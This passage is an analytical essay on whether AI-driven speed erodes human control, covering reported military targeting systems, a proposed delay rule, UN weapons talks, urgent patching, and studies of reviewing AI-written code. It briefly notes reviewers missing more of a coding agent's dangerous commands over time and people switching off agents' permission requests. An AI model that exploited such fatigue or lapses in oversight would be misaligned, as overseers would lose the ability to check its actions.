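Critics doubt that people can exercise judgement when software supplies targets this fast. Their best-known example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Yuval Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, cited six Israeli intelligence officers who said the system had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. They said the army relied on it heavily early in the war, even though a sample check had found it wrong about 10% of the time. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man.

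The Israeli military denied this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders can't inspect the records.

If the officers are right, the short review time was only part of the problem. Checking that a target is a man would catch the software's error if it had marked a woman, but not if it had marked a male teacher or police officer. Spending 20 minutes on the same check would not have caught more of these errors. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people takes about 206 hours, so a handful of officers could approve the whole list in a week.

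Human Rights Watch argues more generally that AI weakens the judgement that the law of war requires. A commander has to decide whether a target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If software gives him a conclusion whose basis he can't examine, he applies the law to facts that may be wrong. Human Rights Watch therefore wants a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states adopt safeguards. As worded, the moratorium might also stop militaries from using AI to discover that a target is a school, so it would make sense to exempt tools that can only remove targets from a target list.

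*Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), found no evidence that introducing Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia during the system's early years. Its headline reports an increase, but the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is still classified, so the increase could have other causes.

Shabibi also describes a night raid by American forces in 2019 on the Islamic State leader's compound in Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the fatal mistake was about who was in it. Faster detection gave the commander one more decision to make during the raid, with very little time for it.

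### A five-second minimum

ARI proposes a legal minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people and on platforms such as ships and aircraft. It would exempt defences against incoming munitions, and commanders could waive it when operations required it.

The number comes from three kinds of evidence, none of which tests how well people review a recommendation to kill.

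| Evidence, as ARI describes it | What ARI infers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers taking back control from an automated car need at least three seconds to grasp the situation, and gain little after seven | Five seconds allows minimal judgement | Recognising traffic is easier than judging whether a target is lawful |
| Soldiers identified forces less well when position data were about ten seconds old | Long delays have a cost | Old data are different from extra time with current data |
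| The Patriot crew had under ten seconds before they shot down the Tornado | Control breaks down quickly | Ten seconds wasn't enough, so five may not be either |

ARI opens its own article with a scene that casts doubt on the number. A naval officer sees a target with a confidence score of 94% and has no time to ask what accounts for the other 6%, or whether the radio signal really came from that vessel, questions she could hardly answer in five seconds.

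The rule also times each recommendation separately, so if ten arrive together, their five seconds run at once and the officer has half a second for each. A better rule would guarantee five seconds of one person's attention for each target. Even then, one person could approve 720 targets an hour and get through the 2,000 targets in Stanley's statement in less than three hours.

A five-second minimum would not have saved the school in Minab, because people had probably reviewed that target a day or more in advance. It could still guard against the narrower danger of a military nominally keeping a person in the loop while its weapons fire faster than anyone can read the screen. ARI presents five seconds as a floor that commanders can raise, and the right minimum for a fixed building would be hours. The waiver is a larger concern, because commanders are most likely to use it when people are under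 the most pressure.

ARI acknowledges that a delay could put American forces at a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons without one. This objection is serious for combat between fast-moving ships or aircraft, where a few seconds may decide who survives, but weak for strikes on buildings.

### The United Nations talks

No treaty yet sets a minimum time or any other specific rule for human control of autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), in The Science Diplomat, reports that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments left open whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also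 resisted binding rules.

These talks may not cover systems like Maven. Human Rights Watch defines autonomous weapons as those that select and attack targets without human intervention, whereas a person approves each target that Maven proposes. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons might therefore not stop a reviewer from approving a target every 20 seconds. Governments discussed decision-support tools like Maven at separate UN meetings in June.

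### Patching software in a hurry

Civilian organisations face a similar problem when someone discovers a dangerous flaw in widely used software. Once attackers know about the flaw, each hour a company waits to install the fix (the patch) adds risk. But a patch can also break the systems it is meant to protect.

In autumn 2026, both delay and haste harmed organisations. On 21 October the makers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Researchers had found the flaws with the help of AI, and news of them leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK (October 2026) reported that by 26 October attackers had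 broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but that there were no reports of mass attacks. The known harm from being unpatched was therefore mostly lost access to websites.

A few weeks later, the US National Security Agency suffered an outage that the director of national intelligence attributed to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026) that it was one of several large outages between 11 and 17 November. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected, so patching can't be blamed for all of them.

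Older cases show how much damage can come from acting too slowly or too quickly. In 2017 the credit agency Equifax left a known flaw unpatched for more than two months, and attackers stole data on about 147 million people. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once and crashed about 8.5 million computers.

The rule for reviews under a deadline also applies here. Suppose a company can try a patch on a few servers for an hour before installing it everywhere. The patch has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million outage, and the trial would reveal the fault 80% of the time, so the trial prevents an average loss of $16,000. If the chance of a successful attack during that hour is 0.1% and an attack would cost $5 million, waiting costs an average of $5,000. The trial is worthwhile unless the chance of a successful attack exceeds 0.32% an hour, in which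 case the company should install the patch everywhere at once.

A company can also make waiting less harmful. If it closes the vulnerable part of its website for an hour, attackers can't reach the flaw while staff test the patch, and staff can reopen that part as soon as they finish. The hardship office's $100 flood payment similarly feeds a family for a few days, which gives a reviewer time to decide carefully whether they qualify for more.

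## Are speed and control opposed or compatible?

A company that tests a patch for an hour before installing it gives up some speed for control. When the hardship office gets bank statements through a data link instead of waiting six days for them, applicants get an answer sooner and caseworkers decide as carefully as before. Both kinds of change are common, and people disagree about which is typical.

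### The argument that speed costs control

People have limited attention, so the more cases they review, the less closely they examine each one. Naito takes this view, arguing that where mistakes are very damaging, the only safe course is to limit how much AI produces. The testers who reviewed a coding agent's permission requests caught fewer dangerous commands as the requests went on, which seems to support his view.

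Limited attention doesn't by itself make speed dangerous, because an organisation could spend the minutes AI saves on review. The argument that speed is dangerous also depends on the claim that rivals save the same minutes, so everyone turns them into more output. Scientific American describes research at one American technology company, where employees who used AI took on more tasks and worked faster. Nathen Harvey leads DORA, a Google research programme that has studied software teams for over a decade. He told TechTarget that there is always pressure to move faster, and that "stability kind of comes second".

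### The argument that they go together

DORA has usually taken the opposite view. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) calls the trade-off between speed and stability a "myth" because the best teams do well on both. In the foreword, Gene Kim, who worked on the research that DORA grew out of, recalls that reliable teams in the 2013 survey already seemed to release small changes often instead of large ones rarely.

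There are good reasons to think speed and control might be compatible. An automated test checks every change in minutes and isn't affected by fatigue. Software that copies an applicant's income from her bank statement makes fewer typing errors than a clerk in a hurry. A reviewer with a complete file decides faster and better. The Swedish mammography trial is probably the best example outside software, since radiologists did far fewer readings and found more cancers.

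### Why it may depend on waste

Removing waste from a process can improve both speed and control, but once the waste is gone, more speed means less control. Suppose the hardship office's caseworkers decide 240 applications a day in a combined 40 hours. They have ten minutes for each, but spend three of them hunting for documents, which leaves seven for judgement. If better software removes the hunting, they can decide 300 a day in the same 40 hours and spend eight minutes judging each one. Any further increase would reduce the time for judgement. At 400 applications a day, they would have only six minutes for each.

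The rule behind these figures is

reviewer hours = cases reviewed × time per case

Speeding up the other steps doesn't reduce the time reviewers have for each case if the office caps the number of cases people review, or if reviewer hours grow as fast as those cases do. If cases grow by a factor g and reviewer hours by a factor h, the time per case changes by a factor of h/g. When the office's applications doubled but its reviewers could work only a fifth more hours, the time per case fell to 60% of what it had been (h/g = 1.2/2 = 0.6).

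The arithmetic is indisputable, so the disagreement is about what organisations do and how much a minute of review achieves. People who consider speed and control opposed doubt that a competitive organisation will limit its number of cases or pay for more reviewers. Others think the two are compatible because they doubt that scrutiny depends on time spent; a reviewer with better tools might catch as many errors in six minutes as she used to in ten. An organisation can check both claims by measuring h/g and the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch.

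In the conference talk *AI is an Amplifier* (2026), Harvey offers a looser version of the view that it depends, presenting AI as magnifying whatever a team already is. This seems to conflict with the idea that wasteful processes have the most to gain. At Adidas, according to Kim, teams that could test and release their work independently became 20% to 30% more productive with AI, while teams tied to a slow central system gained little or nothing. The slow teams had more waste to remove, but using AI to write code faster doesn't remove it.

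### What DORA has measured

Software is a good place to test these positions because researchers have measured speed and stability there for years. DORA's measure of throughput combines how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often a team releases, and how quickly it recovers from a failed release. Its measure of instability combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned fixes. Because quick recovery from failures counts as speed, speed and control overlap partly by definition.

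In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, about 40% were in teams that were both fast and stable. Another 15% were in teams that were stable but slower, and 10% were in teams that struggled with both speed and stability. Many teams are therefore both fast and stable, but many others are stable because they take their time.

The results for AI give less support to the view that the trade-off is a myth. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In 2025, people who used AI more reported higher throughput but still reported higher instability. DORA found no evidence that faster repairs made this instability harmless. Unstable teams still had worse products and more burnout.

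DORA attributes this to teams adapting to work faster while their testing and release systems haven't caught up. Its May 2026 report on the financial return from AI is consistent with that explanation. DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026) summarises the report as a warning that AI scales up existing problems where reviews and workflows are weak, with a dip in productivity for the first one to three months. According to *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), the share of failed changes rises from 5% to 6% in the report's model. A team that also went from 100 changes a month to 200 would have 12 failures a month instead of five.

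The instability may be temporary. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) presents CircleCI data on 22 million automated test runs in August 2026. Teams' main copies of their code were passing tests more often after a five-year low, and developers were fixing broken ones sooner. But most teams weren't delivering faster, and unfinished work was piling up. CircleCI sells testing software, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the recovery suggests that teams can regain control after AI disrupts it.

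### Who reviews the code that AI writes

DORA relies on people's reports about their own teams. Other researchers have used records of the work itself, mostly pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone normally reviews before they are added to the main copy.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for each engineer to complete twice as many pull requests within a year, with the help of AI. The company met the target in ten months. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to 1.5 times its earlier level.

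Review then changed in ways the target didn't measure. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from about 39%. AI reviewers covered 84%, up from 19%. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, people still commented on about two thirds more of them, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied hundreds of firms and found the same bottleneck, but firms responded to it differently. In the August version of the paper, coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% with no significant rise in finished work. They updated the paper in November with data on 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers, and Woodruff (2026) reports the new figures in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. Pull requests rose by 36%. Finished tasks rose by about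 14%, which was only borderline significant. Approval took 56% longer. Firms also moved people from writing code to reviewing it, which raised the work going into review by an estimated 43%.

The reviewer-hours rule shows how different these two cases are.

| | One company with a volume target | 655 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Source | He and colleagues | Chen and Stratton, November version |
| Growth in pull requests (g) | 3.1 times | 1.36 times |
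| Growth in review capacity (h) | 1.5 times as many reviewers | 1.43 times as much review work |
| Time available per pull request (h/g) | 0.48 of the old level | 1.06 of the old level |
| Visible faults | Share of changes later reversed stayed about flat | No significant change in bug reports |

The first column assumes that each reviewer spent as many hours on review as before. If so, review time per pull request roughly halved while the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so review time per line fell by about 70%. At the 655 firms, lines of code rose by 44% and review work by 43%, so review time per line hardly changed.

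Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams respond to large amounts of AI-generated code by rubber-stamping it, but he withdrew the claim when he read the November figures. The figures are hard to reconcile with the view that competition always overrides oversight, since these firms compete too and still moved people into review. But all of them pay for software to analyse their engineering, so they may be more disciplined than most. The company with the volume target did roughly what the pessimists predict, perhaps because its leaders had set a goal for output and none for review, but it is only one company.

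Neither column shows a clear rise in faults, which gives the optimists some support. The automated reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. But the total number of changes tripled, so a flat share still means more faulty changes, and He and colleagues warn that counting reversed changes misses unnoticed defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. A slow decline in quality is therefore much harder to rule out than a sudden collapse.

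Two more datasets show the same pressure on review but don't establish how people respond to it. In Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025*, which draws on the company's customer records, developers using AI merged 98% more pull requests. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) adds that review time at these teams rose by 91% and bugs by 9%. Longer review times could mean closer reading or a longer queue, so they aren't evidence of care or neglect. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers and found that agents working alongside them raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. They attribute the shrinking gains to the stages that people still do. AI may also simply write longer code than the task needs.

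Pressure from executives to shorten review is likely to grow. Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulation of the five years to 2031, output rises by 58% if review continues at its present pace and by 341% if it speeds up as much as coding. As Woodruff points out, companies could speed up review through smaller changes and better tests, or by letting reviewers approve more changes without reading them, and time to approval would fall either way.

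Hiring reviewers will help only slowly, because 83% of the reviews in the data came from people who already knew the code. It will also be slow to help the hardship office, where a new reviewer needs months to learn which exceptions the scheme allows. An organisation that expects AI to bring it more cases should therefore start training reviewers before the cases arrive.

### Why fast, stable teams don't prove that speed is safe

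Suppose one team tests every change automatically, releases 20 times a day, and has to repair 2% of its releases. Another team needs two days to test each release by hand, releases once a week, and has to repair 10%. The first team is both faster and more stable because its tests are automated. If the second team's manager orders a release every day without automating the tests, her staff will have to skip most of them, and more releases will fail.

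Stability can also lead to speed, because a team whose software rarely breaks spends less time on emergencies and can release more often. In a survey like DORA's, researchers try to compare people in similar circumstances, but they question each person only once, and DORA calls its survey a snapshot.

Comparisons between people who use AI and people who don't are hard to interpret when the two groups also work differently. Ng's *At Jellyfish, Turning On AI Code Review Doubled Our PR Throughput* reports that the company doubled its pull requests and had 20% fewer bugs per developer. This is one of the more direct claims that AI improves speed and control together. But users' pull requests were also 82% smaller than non-users'. Splitting the same work into smaller pieces raises the count by itself, and small pieces are easier to review with or without AI. Making pull requests smaller may well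 have been a good change, but it means the gains can't all be attributed to the AI reviewer.

At the company with the volume target, the first developers to adopt AI were already far more productive than their colleagues. He et al. therefore compared each developer with their own earlier work, and used developers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends. They cautiously estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5, well short of the doubling in the company's totals. Even this method can't fully separate the effect of AI from whatever led people to adopt it when they did.

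An office can learn more by choosing at random which applications to speed up. The hardship office could send a random half of its applications through the faster process for a month, plant 80 errors in each half and compare how many the reviewers catch. With so few errors, the difference in catch rates would be uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so the trial would detect a serious loss of scrutiny but not a slight one.

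### How slowness weakens control

A slower process may not be safer, although it has looked that way so far. Kim recalls that in the years before 2013, software releases needed meticulous planning, formal approvals and often hundreds of manual steps, yet still caused so much disruption that teams dared to make them only once a year.

The long gaps between releases were part of the problem. If a team makes 250 changes a year and 2% are faulty, it has to find about five faults among the 250 changes in a yearly release. If the team releases each change separately, the programmer can trace a failure to the change that caused it while she still remembers what she did. A yearly release also contains too much for anyone to examine fully before approving it.

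Backlogs also weaken control over decisions about people, because an applicant usually can't appeal until her case has been decided. English planning law lets developers appeal if a council hasn't decided in time, normally within eight weeks. The hardship office could similarly treat any application it hasn't decided within five days as a refusal that a second caseworker must review. Otherwise applications stuck in the queue, its worst failures, would not appear in its figures on refusals and appeals.

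Delays also make evidence out of date. If applications wait 13 working days, as they would after a month of doubled volume, the bank statement no longer shows what the applicant has to live on. A caseworker might examine it carefully and still reach the wrong answer.

People also work around a process that is too slow. A caseworker who knows a manager may phone her about an urgent family, and the manager may approve the payment without opening the file. Programmers do something similar when they switch off a coding agent's permission requests. A slow process can therefore lead people to handle the most urgent cases, which are often the riskiest, without any checks.

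All of these failures come from time when nobody was examining anything, so they are good reasons to shorten queues but weak reasons to shorten reviews.

### When delay is worth having

A firm could remove the wait before code review begins without losing any scrutiny, because no faults are caught during that time. Woodruff defends slow review, arguing that the delay is the safeguard working. Firms produced 36% more pull requests but only about 14% more finished tasks, with no more reported bugs, and he concludes that reviewers were catching bad code and sending it back. Some surely were, since they wrote 39% more comments on each change. But code also waited 60% longer for a reviewer to begin, so part of the delay was not review.

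Waiting can still be useful if it gives the people affected time to object. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because a later hearing comes too late for someone with nothing to live on. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court allowed officials to stop disability benefits before a full hearing. It weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much a hearing would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government. This test is similar to the earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost, but the Court did not assign monetary values to these factors.

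Delay protects people when it postpones something bad for them. The welfare recipients kept their payments while they waited for the hearing, but an applicant for a hardship payment has no money while she waits, so a delay before an approval only harms her. An office that slows every decision equally will therefore hurt many of the people it means to protect.

People also have to know what they might object to. If an office holds a refusal letter overnight without telling the applicant, its staff may spot a pattern, but she can't correct a mistake about her own life. Telling people isn't enough by itself, either. Australians who received Robodebt letters had time to respond, but many no longer had the payslips they needed to disprove the debt.

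The hardship office could instead send each applicant it intends to refuse a short message with the fact that counts against her, such as "Your statement shows an income of $3,000. Is that right?", and give her two days to reply by phone or text. Software can write the message, and a caseworker can check it against the file while deciding the case. If 80 people were messaged each day and a quarter of them replied, at five minutes per reply, the work would take 100 minutes and cost $50 a day. At $2,000 for a wrongful refusal, the messages would cover their cost if they prevented one every 40 days, and the office makes more than one a day. Approved applicants would get their money as quickly as before.
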